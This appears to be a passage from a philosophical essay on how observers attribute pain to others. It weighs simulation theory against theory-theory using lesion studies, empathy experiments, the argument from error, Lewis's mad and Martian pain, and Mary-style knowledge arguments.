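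Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) later used the same task in *Dissociated Deficits between Explicit and Implicit Empathetic Pain Perception in Neurofibromatosis*. Participants look at photographs of a hand or foot in a painful or harmless situation. In the explicit part, they say whether the person is in pain. In the implicit part, they say whether the limb is a left or a right one, and the researchers measure how the painful content affects their answers.

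Gu's patients with insula damage had deficits in both parts. The explicit part tests whether observers detect pain, not how much they think the injury hurts or how they feel. This result is what one would expect if the anterior insula produces resonance and resonance produces the judgment. It is a serious problem for pure theory-theory, which predicts that someone who still knows what knives do to fingers should be able to see that a cut finger hurts.

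The result is also hard to reconcile with a hybrid modelled on Barlassina's account of disgust. The photographs showed injuries but no faces, and patients with Huntington's disease could still recognize disgust from evidence that didn't include faces. If Gu's patients had trouble judging pain from the photographs because they no longer resonated, resonance plays a larger part in attributing pain than either kind of hybrid allows.

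But there were only three of them, and a larger study of stroke patients had less clear results. In *Deficits in cognitive and affective theory of mind*, Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Ronchi and colleagues (2020) asked 40 patients and 24 healthy people to read short stories and choose between two answers to a question about each. Twelve stories were about pain, twelve about emotions, twelve about beliefs, and twelve about outdated photographs or maps. The last twelve involved no people and served as a control, because someone who has trouble with language, memory or attention should do badly on them too.

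Seven of the 40 patients did worse than the healthy group on the pain stories. Five of the seven also did worse on at least one other kind of story, and two of those five did worse on all four kinds. Only one patient, P.E., had a problem that was clearly specific to pain. He got 7 of the 12 pain stories right, when guessing would have given him 6. He got 10 right on the stories about photographs and beliefs, and 9 right on those about emotions.

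P.E.'s stroke had damaged the back of his right insula, not the front. He was reading about pain, so he had no injury or face to react to. If damage to a region that responds to one's own pain can impair inferences about pain in a story, some of what people know about pain may be stored in the pain system. That would contradict the version of theory-theory that Stich and Nichols defend, which holds that this knowledge is stored elsewhere.

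Concluding this from one patient would be risky. Someone whose true accuracy was 10 out of 12 would score 7 or less about 4% of the time by chance, so one or two in a group of 40 such people would score that low. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues also looked across the whole group for brain networks whose disruption predicted poor performance. They found such networks for beliefs and emotions but not for pain.

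Another patient, M.S., had damage that extended to the front of the right insula. He did badly on the emotion stories but got 10 of the 12 pain stories right, which was within the normal range. His score suggests that people with damage in this area can still attribute pain when a story gives them the facts. The stroke patients could also take as long as they liked, whereas in the version of Gu's task that Xue and colleagues used, each picture disappeared after 2.5 seconds.

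### Lost resonance or a loss of something else

The time limit matters because a person who thinks slowly or has trouble concentrating might fail to detect pain in a brief picture without having lost any resonance. Gu's nine patients with damage elsewhere make this explanation less likely, since they had also been through brain surgery or illness. But the anterior insula could contribute more to speed or attention than the areas damaged in those nine.

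*Neuropsychological Patterns Following Lesions of the Anterior Insula* (Tomasino, Marin and colleagues, 2014) examined 40 patients with tumours in this region. Patients with left-sided damage had cognitive deficits, while those with right-sided damage performed normally on every test, except for one who had trouble with visual planning. General cognitive decline could therefore plausibly explain impaired pain judgments after left-sided damage, but it is unlikely to explain them after right-sided damage.

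Xue and colleagues gave Gu's task to 20 adults with neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that often affects attention and other mental abilities, and to 20 healthy people. In the explicit part, the patients detected pain about as well as the healthy group (d′ of 1.86 against 2.02) and weren't reliably slower. In the implicit part, they took 1,126 milliseconds on average to tell left from right, against 962 for the healthy group, and the painful content affected the two groups' accuracy differently. Xue and colleagues attribute these differences to a general difficulty with more demanding tasks.

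So a deficit in the implicit part is weak evidence of lost resonance. The same experiment makes the explicit deficit in Gu's patients look more important, because people with mild general difficulties did not have it. The comparison is imperfect because a tumour operation may impair thinking more than neurofibromatosis does, and these patients had passed a screening test for cognitive impairment.

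Insula damage can also affect how people understand their own feelings. *Acquired alexithymia following damage to the anterior insula* reports that patients who had lost more than 15% of this region had more trouble identifying and describing their emotions than patients with less damage or none. The link remained after the researchers controlled for total brain damage. On Goldman's model, such a patient might produce a pain-like state when she sees a cut finger but then fail to classify that state as pain. A theory-theorist could say instead that she has lost some of her general grasp of feelings, her own and other people's, and applies what remains less reliably. Both explanations predict that she will judge pain badly even if she still resonates.

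Damage to the insula may not stop people from having the kind of state that simulation reproduces. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, and still experienced his own pain emotionally. Six stroke patients with insula damage appeared to have pain asymbolia, but their damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and nobody has replicated the finding. Other patients with insula damage have become less sensitive to pain, and some more sensitive.

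If simulation means reusing the mechanism that makes one's own pain unpleasant, and that mechanism can work without the insula, then losing the insula does not necessarily end simulation. A simulationist could reply that the insula is needed only for the reuse, when the brain has to produce pain without an injury. That is possible, but the claim is then that the insula helps people respond to others, which is weaker than the claim that it produces a shared pain.

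To find out why these patients misjudge pain, researchers would need to measure their resonance and their judgments together. They could record patients' bodily responses to pictures of injuries and ask, without a time limit, whether the person pictured is in pain. They could also ask an equally difficult question about the same pictures that doesn't involve feelings, such as whether the knife is touching the finger. If patients answered that question well, missed the pain even with unlimited time, and missed it most often when their bodies responded least, lost resonance would be the best explanation. If extra time removed the deficit, the patients would already have had the knowledge they needed.

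## Judging the pain of those who react differently from oneself

Drugs and brain damage rarely weaken resonance without affecting anything else. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying whom the observer judges instead of altering the observer. If an injury would hurt both people equally, simulation and inference lead to the same judgment, and a correct answer doesn't show which one the observer used. But if something that would hurt the observer doesn't hurt the other person, the observer's own response is the wrong model, and he can judge correctly only if something corrects it.

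An anaesthetic creates this situation, but an unfamiliar exception makes a better test because people may have learned about anaesthetics separately.

### Patients who feel pain from a cotton swab

Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2010), in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, scanned 24 people and analysed the results of 23. The participants saw photographs of hands and upper arms, with a needle entering the skin or a cotton swab touching it. According to the cover story, some photographs showed patients who had ringing in the ears but normal feeling. The others showed patients with a rare neurological disease that made a soft touch hurt and a needle feel like no more than a touch.

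Before each block of 12 pictures, participants learned which kind of patient they were about to see. Their task was to imagine the patient's feelings vividly. After some pictures they rated the patient's pain from 0 to 100. After others they saw the patient's face, either pained or neutral, and said whether the expression matched what the patient had felt. These were the error rates in the matching task:

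| Patient | Object | Did it hurt, according to the cover story? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Needle | Yes | 3% |
| Ordinary | Swab | No | 0.6% |
| Neurological | Needle | No | 8.7% |
| Neurological | Swab | Yes | 2.69% |

The pain ratings closely followed the cover story. Participants rated a painful swab about as highly as a painful needle. But they rated harmless needles as slightly more painful than harmless swabs, and they took longer to start rating the harmless needles (1,366 milliseconds against 1,224, a difference of borderline statistical significance).

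After the scan, participants looked at some of the pictures again and rated their emotions. Harmless needles had caused them more personal distress than harmless swabs, but no more concern. So their concern depended on what they believed about the patient, while their distress depended partly on what a needle would have done to them.

Seeing painful swabs activated the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, much as seeing painful needles did. Harmless needles activated the anterior insula more than harmless swabs did. They also produced more activity in the right inferior frontal cortex, which helps people hold back habitual responses, and in a part of the prefrontal cortex that Lamm and colleagues link to telling self and other apart. The statistical threshold for these comparisons was lenient, so some of the differences may be false positives. A separate group, whose eye movements were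 tracked outside the scanner, didn't look away from the harmless needles, so looking away probably doesn't explain the extra activity.

### What corrected the participants' reactions

Participants could judge the same photograph of a needle as painful or harmless only by using what the researchers had told them. This rules out pure simulation, which predicts that they would attribute their own reaction to everyone. The result also matches what a simulation-led hybrid predicts, since participants seem to have started from their own reaction and corrected it slightly too little.

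However, a theory-theorist can also explain the errors. People had applied the rule "needles hurt" all their lives and had only just learned the exception, and it takes effort to apply a new exception to an old rule. Lamm and colleagues compare their experiment to tasks that require people to switch rules. This explanation also fits the good results with painful swabs, because people have no strong habit of thinking about whether swabs hurt.

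The higher distress is harder to explain by a rule alone. But it isn't resonance in the strict sense, because the needles didn't hurt these patients. With an ordinary patient, the same reaction would have been resonance. The distress may have raised the pain ratings, or participants may simply have disliked looking at needles and judged the pain separately.

The study's main limitation is that participants were told to imagine the patients' feelings. In another part of the experiment, they only checked the photographs for physical oddities, such as a needle without a tip, and the needles produced no detectable activity in pain-related regions. So the sight of a needle may not be enough to set off the reaction. In the hypnosis experiment, however, surgical scenes activated the anterior insula even though people were only looking for left hands. If the instruction to imagine caused the reaction,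 people who just want to know whether a needle hurts might apply the rule about neurological patients without having any reaction to correct.

Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the cover story and asking them only whether each patient is in pain. They could also have some participants remember a long number while they answer. Spaulding notes that deliberate theorizing is difficult when people have something else on their minds, so these participants should make more errors about harmless needles. If they were also more distressed, and the most distressed made the most errors, that would be better evidence that their own reaction was influencing their judgment.

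The study also can't show how people discover that someone differs from them. The researchers told participants what the difference was, and participants had to remember and apply it. The researchers also deliberately used photographs without faces, so participants couldn't have learned of the difference from a patient's calm expression.

### Egocentric errors as evidence for simulation

Rating a harmless needle as painful is the kind of egocentric error that simulationists predict. They also use such errors to answer the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who objects that motives, beliefs and desires are too diverse for simulation to explain how well people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people see and reason in very similar ways, and that they often do make egocentric errors where they differ. One such error is the curse of knowledge, in which people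 assume that others know what they know.

The false consensus effect is similar, but concerns opinions and choices. Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, discuss a 1977 experiment in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed expected 60% of other students to agree, while those who refused expected only 27% to. Short and Riggs consider this strong evidence for simulation, because an observer who starts from his own state will make this error if he doesn't adjust.

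A theory-theorist could say that people apply the rule that others mostly share their beliefs. Short and Riggs answer that such a rule, though simple to state, is complicated to apply. If an observer assumed that another person shared most of his beliefs, some of those beliefs would contradict what he already knew she believed. But a simulator who starts from his own beliefs would seem to have the same problem. The rule is easier to apply to pain, since the observer only has to assume that an injury hurts others about as much as it hurts him.

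Egocentric errors may also be weak evidence about how people work out what others think or feel. WBA, the patient who had trouble with the pizza box, attributed false beliefs correctly when he didn't know the truth himself. Saxe adds that he failed a range of self-control tests that didn't involve other minds. Healthy people who say that a harmless needle hurts may likewise have trouble suppressing their own answer. The extra activity in the right inferior frontal cortex fits this explanation, which is compatible with both simulation and theorizing.

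### The argument from error

Other errors are harder for simulationists to explain. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) starts with the example of a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above a pool. When people draw the path of a rubber ring after it leaves the slide, many continue the curve, although nothing is pushing the ring round any more. Someone who tested this with a small model slide would also make mistakes, but they would fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. Mistakes all in one direction suggest that people are applying a false theory of motion.

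Applied to other minds, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an observer simulates someone and gets the wrong answer, he has put the wrong things into the simulation.
2. His errors should therefore be scattered, or else lean towards his own knowledge and reactions.
3. Some common errors about other minds do neither.
4. These errors match people's beliefs about how minds work.
5. So people probably make them by applying those beliefs.

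Saxe grants that simulation easily explains the curse of knowledge. Her best counterexample to simulation is an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. They both watch a bead go from the round dish into a bag, under cover, but only the child knows that it is green. The child is then asked what colour the adult thinks it is. The adult can know only that it is red or green. A child who simulated the adult properly would say so, and one who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say green. Most four-year-olds say red, and none say yellow. They seem to be following the rule that "ignorance means you get it wrong".

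Adults make similar errors. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, spouses rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and predicted how their partner would answer. They claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their partner to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected this even more strongly. Saxe calls the error naive cynicism, after Kruger and Gilovich, and attributes it to the widespread belief that people are self-serving.

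Short and Riggs reject the second step, arguing that simulations can go wrong in a consistent direction because a calm observer leaves out the biases that affect someone under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they thought were electric shocks up to the strongest one. Fourteen Yale students who had read a detailed description of the experiment predicted that at most 3% of people would go that far. According to Short and Riggs, the students imagined the situation but felt none of the pressure to obey, so they left it out of their simulation.

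This is a plausible explanation of Milgram's result. However, it makes simulation harder to test, since simulationists can explain many wrong predictions by naming a bias that the observer left out. Short and Riggs also apply their idea to people who are too cynical about others. But the husbands and wives attributed a bias that their spouses didn't show, so an omitted bias isn't enough to explain their error. Short and Riggs explain the bead result differently, by combining simulation with children's limited capacity to process information.

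Theory-theorists also disagree about what errors show. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols were the first to use the argument from error against simulation, but they later concluded that people probably do simulate where their judgments are accurate. Saxe replies that a folk theory is usually accurate too, because its simplifications would be useless if they didn't normally work. So accuracy, like egocentric error, isn't a reliable sign of simulation.

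Saxe's argument is about beliefs and knowledge, and she allows that mirroring may help explain how people perceive basic emotions. To extend the argument to pain, we would need errors that move observers' judgments towards what they believe about pain and away from their own reactions. The experiment with the actress may provide one, since participants seem to have applied the rule about stoicism even when she showed her pain openly. Cynicism about pain could provide another. If assessors with bad backs still underrated claimants' back pain, and did so most when they believed that claimants exaggerate, their own pain could hardly explain the error.

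Saxe accepts that a hybrid account can explain all these errors. In her version, the observer's theory of mind determines what goes into the simulation and what adjustments he makes. Participants in the swab experiment, for example, could have treated a swab as a needle and then imagined the needle. But such an account lacks the main attraction of simulation, which is that the observer doesn't need to know how minds work.

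### Mad pain and Martian pain

The neurological patients differed from the participants only in what caused their pain. David Lewis imagined more extreme differences in his 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". His madman is a human being whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he does not want to get rid of it. Lewis's Martian reacts to injuries as humans do, but his pain consists of the inflation of cavities in his feet. Philosophers conventionally take the corresponding physical state in humans to be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres.

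| Who is in pain | Causes | Effects | Physical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological patient | Unusual | Ordinary | Presumably ordinary |
| Madman | Unusual | Unusual | Ordinary |
| Martian | Ordinary | Ordinary | Alien |
| Mad Martian | Unusual | Unusual | Alien |

Neither simulation nor everyday theorizing lets an observer recognize the madman's pain. An observer who imagines exercising before breakfast, as the madman does, will expect him to be hungry. The observer can't mirror a grimace because the madman doesn't make one, and working backwards from his crossed legs and snapping fingers is more likely to suggest impatience than pain. The folk theory of pain doesn't help either, because the madman is an exception to every law in it. He may not even complain. Lewis (1983) says in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that part of pain's normal role is to make people judge that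 they are in pain, and the madman's pain might have lost that part too.

An observer could discover that the madman is in pain by examining the madman's nervous system, if he knew which physical state is pain in other people. The observer could then simulate the pain fairly well, because it has the same physical basis as his own. But he would have to ignore all the cues he normally relies on to know when to imagine pain. Simulation might help him imagine the madman's pain, but he would already have attributed it by inference.

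The Martian's pain is easy to judge. If a door shuts on his finger and he yells, an observer can infer that he is in pain from the same rules the observer uses for humans. The observer can also get the right answer by imagining the door closing on his own finger. But it is doubtful that this counts as simulating the Martian's pain, because the combined definition requires both to have the same kind of physical mechanism, and the observer has nerves where the Martian has inflatable cavities. A simulationist could relax the definition to require only the same kind of process, since different physical structures can carry out one process. Humans could then simulate Martians, but simulation would no longer be tied to any particular part of the brain.

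Lewis wanted a theory on which the madman and the Martian are both in pain. His solution, as Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, is that a state counts as pain *for a population* if it has the usual causes and effects of pain in nearly all of that population's members. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that counts as pain for the appropriate population. The madman is therefore in pain when his C-fibres fire, because he is human and that state is pain for human beings, and the Martian is in pain when his foot cavities inflate, because that state is pain for Martians.

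Lewis gives four criteria for choosing the appropriate population: it is the human population, the individual belongs to it, he is typical of it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward objects that these don't settle the case of the mad Martian, because three populations each meet two of them. The human population meets the first criterion and is a natural kind. Martians are a natural kind that the mad Martian belongs to. Mad Martians are a smaller group that he belongs to and is typical of. Lewis thinks that the mad Martian is in pain when his foot cavities inflate, but his theory doesn't imply this if the criteria have equal weight. Alward considers giving some of them less weight, but finds that this causes problems in other cases.

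This dispute about what pain is also matters for how people attribute it. Even someone who knew every physical fact about the mad Martian would have to decide whom to compare him with before concluding that he was in pain. If Lewis is right, inferring pain in very unusual cases also depends on a judgment of likeness, though not likeness to the observer.

### The likeness principle

Spaulding's point about similarity suggests that an observer can simulate another person's pain accurately only to the extent that the two are alike, unless the observer has information that corrects the simulation. The reply to Dennett's bridge example relies on people being alike, so it doesn't help when they differ.

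The observer and the other person have to be alike in whatever leads from an injury to pain. A stranger from another continent may be more like the observer in this respect than a close colleague with a rare nerve disease.

An observer can use information about another person to correct a simulation before or after running it. Suppose a neurological disease makes the touch of a swab painful to a patient. The observer can imagine a needle instead of the swab, or he can imagine the swab, feel no pain, and raise his estimate because he knows about the disease. Imagining a needle gives him some idea of how much the touch hurts, if a needle is the right substitute. He can't use this method if nothing in his own experience resembles the patient's pain.

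Theorizing about someone very different also works only if the observer knows the relevant facts about her. Most of what he knows about pain comes from people who react much as he does, which is why the madman would fool a theorist as easily as a simulator. The theorist's one advantage is that he can add an exception to his theory as soon as he learns of it. Simulation alone would never reveal the exception, because an observer who hadn't heard of the neurological disease would conclude that the needle hurt every time he imagined it going in.

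## Whether inference alone gives an understanding of pain

An observer who knows the right facts can judge someone's pain correctly even when his own reaction would mislead him. But he might do so without understanding what pain is. A deaf piano tuner with an electronic meter could find every flat string in a piano without knowing what a flat string sounds like. Likewise, an observer might infer that the woman's finger hurts, and that she will want ice for it, without understanding what he is attributing to her.

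The philosopher Stephen Biggs has worked out how simulation might matter here. Biggs (2007), in *The phenomenal mindreader*, separates the claim that people sometimes simulate what others feel from the claim that doing so plays an important part in attributing mental states. He defends the first claim with experiments on empathy and imitation. Biggs (2009), in *Phenomenal concepts in mindreading*, turns to the second and identifies three roles that simulating a feeling could play. In the case of the door, they come to this:

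- It could cause the attribution. The man judges that the woman is in pain because he has simulated her pain.
- It could facilitate the attribution. He would have made the judgment anyway, but simulating makes it easier, so that he is perhaps quicker or estimates her pain more accurately.
- It could deepen his understanding of her. He already judges that she is in pain, and simulating gives him a better grasp of what she is going through.

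Biggs argues that simulation sometimes plays the third role, whether or not it plays either of the others.

Experiments on accuracy bear only on the first two roles. Patients who have never felt pain can attribute it, so an attribution doesn't have to come from simulating pain. The placebo pill lowered people's ratings of someone else's shocks, which may mean that resonance facilitates such estimates. But neither finding measures how well anyone understood the pain. If a patient who has never felt pain and a man who once crushed his own finger both rate the woman's pain at 7 out of 10, their ratings are equally accurate, but their understanding may still differ. So theory-theorists can't answer the objection by citing accurate ratings.

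### Why a description may fall short of a copy

Alonso argues in detail that people understand experiences better by simulating them than by theorizing about them:

1. To represent a property of someone's mental state, a theory of mind has to describe it.
2. To represent such a property, a simulation has to replicate it.
3. The properties of conscious experience are too hard for people to describe in the terms of their theory of mind, but not too hard to replicate.
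4. So people can represent these properties by simulating but not by theorizing.

Alonso counts a thought as representing a property only if it describes or copies the property well enough to give the thinker some understanding of it. This requires more than referring to the property. On some theories of meaning, people who knew no chemistry could still think about H2O, because their concept of water referred to it. Alonso accepts that people can refer to pain in this way when they theorize, so his conclusion doesn't rule out attributing pain by theorizing. A theorist who judges that the woman is in pain is thinking about the right state, and his judgment can be true.

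The second premise is only that a simulation *must* copy a property to represent it, but the conclusion requires copying to be enough. Alonso fills the gap by adding that people can introspect the copy and use it in a thought, such as "her experience is like *this*". Understanding then depends on something like Goldman's introspective stage. A man whose simulation stayed entirely unconscious would copy the woman's distress without understanding her any better.

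Most of the argument rests on the third premise. Alonso has four properties in mind, and illustrates them with the experience of looking at the Mona Lisa. They don't all carry over to pain:

| Property | In seeing the Mona Lisa | In the pain of a crushed finger |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal character | What it is like to see the painting | What it is like to have the pain |
| Perspective | How the painting looks from one position rather than another | Probably none |
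| Fineness of grain | One exact shade, not just "brown" | One exact intensity, not just "severe" |
| Richness | More detail than a single thought can hold | Little, if the pain is simple |

Alonso concedes that only sight and hearing clearly involve a perspective and that simple pains are not very rich. His argument about pain therefore depends mainly on phenomenal character and fineness of grain.

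People can tell thousands of shades apart but have far fewer concepts of colours, and Alonso finds it plausible that they can also feel more intensities of pain than they have concepts for. He thinks people can't attribute an exact intensity by theorizing, because they theorize with general concepts. This is doubtful for pain, because a theorist can use numbers and put someone's pain at 63 out of 100 as easily as he can call it severe. He may be unable to say how a 63 feels, but that problem concerns the pain's phenomenal character rather than its intensity.

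Simulating may not capture the exact intensity either. Alonso borrows an example from the philosopher Sean Kelly, in which someone can tell two red poker chips apart side by side but can't say whether a chip he sees now matches one he saw earlier. Alonso uses it to show that a thought about "that shade I saw an hour ago" is too coarse to pick out an exact shade. But someone who imagines a crushed finger also relies on memory, often of an injury from years ago. The resulting state may have an exact intensity, but nothing ensures that it matches that of the woman's pain.

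Alonso gives two reasons why people can't describe phenomenal character. First, researchers who study consciousness don't agree on what it is, so an ordinary folk theory is unlikely to describe how pain feels. Second, even if scientists found the right theory, it would probably be too complicated to use in everyday life, just as a physicist doesn't catch a ball by calculating its path. Biggs also thinks that people can't in practice describe experiences, but according to Alonso, he attributes this to their richness. Alonso answers that the experience of a plain red screen isn't rich, yet nobody can describe it to a person born blind. Pain supports Alonso's answer, because a dull ache is about as simple as an experience can be and seems no easier to explain to someone who has never had one.

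Both of these reasons concern human limits. Alonso accepts that a being with an advanced enough theory of mind could in principle represent all four properties by theorizing. This is a large concession, because relying on inference then doesn't rule out understanding. The concession also depends on the assumption that a good enough description would convey how an experience feels, which some philosophers deny.

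The claim that people *can* copy these properties is weaker for pain than for sight. Alonso's evidence is that simulations seem, on introspection, to have a phenomenal character and that they use many of the same brain areas as the states they copy. He points out that watching someone get hurt often feels unpleasant. But unpleasantness is only one component of pain, and most people who see an injury report nothing more specific. When Krishnan and colleagues asked people to imagine injuries to their own hands and feet, the brain pattern for felt pain didn't appear. So simulation probably helps most observers understand how bad a pain is more than it helps them understand its other qualities.

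### A pain scientist who has never been hurt

People who doubt that any description could convey a feeling usually cite a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982, which Cath (2024) retells in *Knowing What It Is Like*. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a room where she can see only black and white. She knows every physical truth, including everything physical that happens in the brain when people see colours. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some truths are not physical, since Mary already knew all the physical ones.

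Suppose instead that Mary was born unable to feel pain and has become a pain scientist. She knows which nerves respond to a crushed finger, what happens in the brain, and how loudly the victim will probably cry out. Then a new treatment repairs her nerves, and the next day she shuts her finger in a door. It is natural to say she finds out what pain is like.

Alonso needs only a more modest version of the story, in which the protagonist starts with the folk theory of pain instead of a complete science. Hardly anyone would expect her to learn from the folk theory how a crushed finger feels, and this version implies nothing about whether everything is physical.

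Many philosophers who think pain is a physical state say that Mary gains a new concept of a state she already knew about. Before her treatment, she could think of pain only in scientific terms. Now she has a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about an experience that normally depends on having had it. In the account that Papineau first defended in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, she must be able to focus on the experience when she has it and recreate it in imagination at other times. She can then form thoughts that begin "the experience:" and continue with the experience itself or an imagined copy, much as someone can refer to a word by quoting it.

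Heal, in *Minds, Brains and Indexicals*, considers a similar idea. Someone who doesn't know the name of a tune can tell others what his friend sang by singing it. Similarly, thinking that a friend has a pain in her toes might be thinking that she feels *thus*, where the thinker supplies a pain-like imagining. Heal tries this by thinking of someone who feels as if her toenails are coming out of her right foot, and reports that even writing the sentence was unpleasant in a way that centred on her own toes.

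Heal's proposal separates how an observer reaches a judgment from what he judges. By her rule about rational transitions, the man in the corridor has to theorize to work out that the woman is in pain, but his resulting thought could still contain a little imagined pain. Two radiologists, one of whom has never been in pain, might infer from the same X-ray, by the same steps, that a patient's wrist hurts, but only the other could think of the hurt by imagining pain.

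This doesn't mean that an observer has to resonate every time he attributes pain. Heal allows the imagined element to be barely present, provided the thinker is ready to imagine the pain more fully. Papineau revised his account partly because of a similar problem. After seeing a red rose, Mary can truly think that she is neither having *that* experience now nor imagining it, but on his earlier account she would have to have it or imagine it to think this. His revised account drops this requirement and compares phenomenal concepts to the stored sensory patterns people use to recognize a bird they have seen before. If Papineau is right, an observer may need to have felt pain before to think of it in this way, but he can attribute it on a particular occasion without feeling anything.

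David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains abilities instead of a concept or a piece of information. For Lewis, knowing what pain is like means knowing how to imagine, remember and recognize it, while for Nemirow it means only knowing how to imagine it. An observer who can only infer pain would then lack a skill but wouldn't be ignorant of any fact about pain. Cath combines this with the view that knowing what something is like involves knowing an answer to a question. He thinks that in ordinary contexts we say someone knows what an experience is like only if she knows a truth about how it feels and also has abilities like those Lewis describes.

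Cath also argues that such knowledge comes in degrees, and he distinguishes three grades of it:

- *Gold*: the person has had the experience and formed her concept of how it feels by attending to it.
- *Silver*: she hasn't had it, but she has had similar experiences and can use them to imagine it.
- *Bronze*: she knows some truths about how it feels from testimony, stories or theories, but has no similar experience to draw on.

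Most people probably have silver knowledge of many of the pains they attribute. For example, someone who has never crushed a finger may well have hit one with a hammer. Gold knowledge isn't always better. Cath imagines one person who has often been in a certain room but can't form mental images, and another who has only seen a photograph of it but has an excellent visual imagination. The second person may be better at imagining what it is like to look around the room.

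Before her treatment, Mary the pain scientist has at least bronze knowledge. Whether she can reach silver depends on whether pain has parts. Cath discusses a suggestion by the philosophers Kind and Werner that some simple experiences, perhaps including seeing red, have no internal structure, so nobody could build them up from other experiences. Pain as a whole seems to have parts. Mary has felt nausea, grief and firm pressure on her finger, so she knows something of the unpleasantness, the location and the wish for a sensation to stop. If pain also has a quality that no other experience shares, she can't imagine that part of it.

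The shop assistant with congenital insensitivity to pain provides a little real evidence on this. She seems to have recognized her first headache as a headache, although its location, and perhaps her doctor, would have helped. Recognizing an experience is one of Lewis's three abilities, so she may have had some of that ability before she ever felt pain.

### Whether knowing what pain does is enough

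Traditional functionalists deny that Mary was missing anything. As Papineau explains, they took every concept of a conscious state to be the concept of something with certain causes and effects. The pain scientist knows the causes and effects of pain better than anyone, so on this view she already has every concept of pain. The man in the corridor also understands pain, if he knows the folk theory of it.

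Papineau, himself a physicalist, says that philosophers now widely consider this answer unsatisfactory because Mary clearly lacks some concepts of colour experiences before she leaves her room. Functionalists can reasonably ask for more than an intuition, such as something that the new concept enables her to do. The obvious candidates are Lewis's abilities, which a functionalist can accept. Lewis held both that pain is whatever state plays a certain role and that Mary gains only know-how. But his example of a madman, whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects, shows that an observer who knows the role can't always tell who is in pain.

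Functionalism is more plausible as an account of what people mean by "pain". Geurts (2023), in *Why folk-psychology is not about the mind*, argues that everyday words for mental states don't track private experience, because people's experiences differ so much. If that is true of pain, someone can know what the word means without knowing how anyone's pain feels. But such large differences would also be a problem for simulationists. The man could use the memory of his own hammer blow to work out how a crushed finger would feel to *him*, but her pain might feel quite different.

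The functionalist's observer also understands more than the piano tuner with his meter. He knows that the woman wants her pain to stop, and so that it matters to her. That is an important part of understanding pain, and he can learn it without ever having been hurt. But unlike someone who has burned a hand, he may not know why anyone would want so badly to be rid of pain.

### Whether an image can represent a feeling

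Alonso, Heal and Papineau all assume that people can use imagination to think about how an experience feels. In *Imagining Experiences*, Langland-Hassan questions whether mental images give people any special and accurate way of doing this. He challenges Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of imagination. People imagine something *perceptually* by putting themselves in a state like perceiving it, and *sympathetically* by putting themselves in a state like the thing itself, which works only if the thing is a mental state.

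Suppose someone pictures a beach ball. Her image resembles the visual experience she would have if she saw one, so she is imagining the ball perceptually. Because the image resembles that experience, she is also imagining the experience sympathetically. The image alone therefore doesn't settle whether she is thinking about the ball or about what it is like to see one.

Her purpose might settle it, but Langland-Hassan also describes a case in which the purposes are the same. Owen is awake during brain surgery and uses mirrors to watch the part of his brain that produces his current visual experience. Langland-Hassan supposes that the experience is identical to this brain state and that Owen believes so. Owen first forms an image to think about his experience, then forms one to think about the brain state he can see. He uses the same kind of image to think about the same thing, and because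 he believes the experience and the brain state are identical, his purpose is the same too. Neither image seems to give him a special insight into how the experience feels. Langland-Hassan admits this doesn't prove there is no such insight, but he thinks people who imagine experiences often credit them with properties they don't have.

He also takes pain to be a way of perceiving one's own body. A person with phantom pain, for example, misperceives a limb that is no longer there. If so, imagining a pain in the finger means imagining the finger in a certain condition, for instance with damaged tissue. The man who vividly imagines the door closing on his hand would then be representing an injury, which a theorist can also do.

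Langland-Hassan's argument is weaker for pain than for sight. He concedes that if some sensory states are not perceptions, people can imagine them sympathetically without imagining anything they could perceive, and many philosophers would say pain is one of these states. He also exempts accounts on which people point inwardly to an experience without using an image as part of the thought. Alonso favours such an account, so Alonso's argument could hold even if Langland-Hassan is right about images.

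### Whether attributing pain requires imagining being someone

So far the objection has been that a theorist attributes pain without fully understanding it. Robert Gordon has an argument that someone with no capacity to simulate couldn't attribute pain at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

1. To represent something as having mental states, an observer has to represent it as a subject, another "I", and not as a mere object.
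2. To represent something as another "I" is to represent it as something he might imaginatively put himself in the place of.
3. So an observer who can't simulate can't represent anyone as having mental states.

People can also imagine being a suspension bridge, which might seem to show that the second step is absurd. Gordon replies that they can just as fancifully imagine that a bridge has a mind.

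According to the argument, an observer who attributes pain must be able to put themselves in someone's place, but they need not do so every time or ever have been in pain. A patient who has never felt pain can still imagine being the woman in the corridor and hearing the door slam. So the argument gives no reason to doubt that such patients attribute pain. It gives reason to doubt this only of observers who can't imagine being anyone else.

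The second step is still open to doubt. Nagel argued that people can't imagine what it is like for a bat to find its way by echolocation, but they can easily think that there *is* something it is like. Alonso holds that they can have this thought by theorizing alone. Gordon could reply that they are still putting themselves in the bat's place, though very badly.

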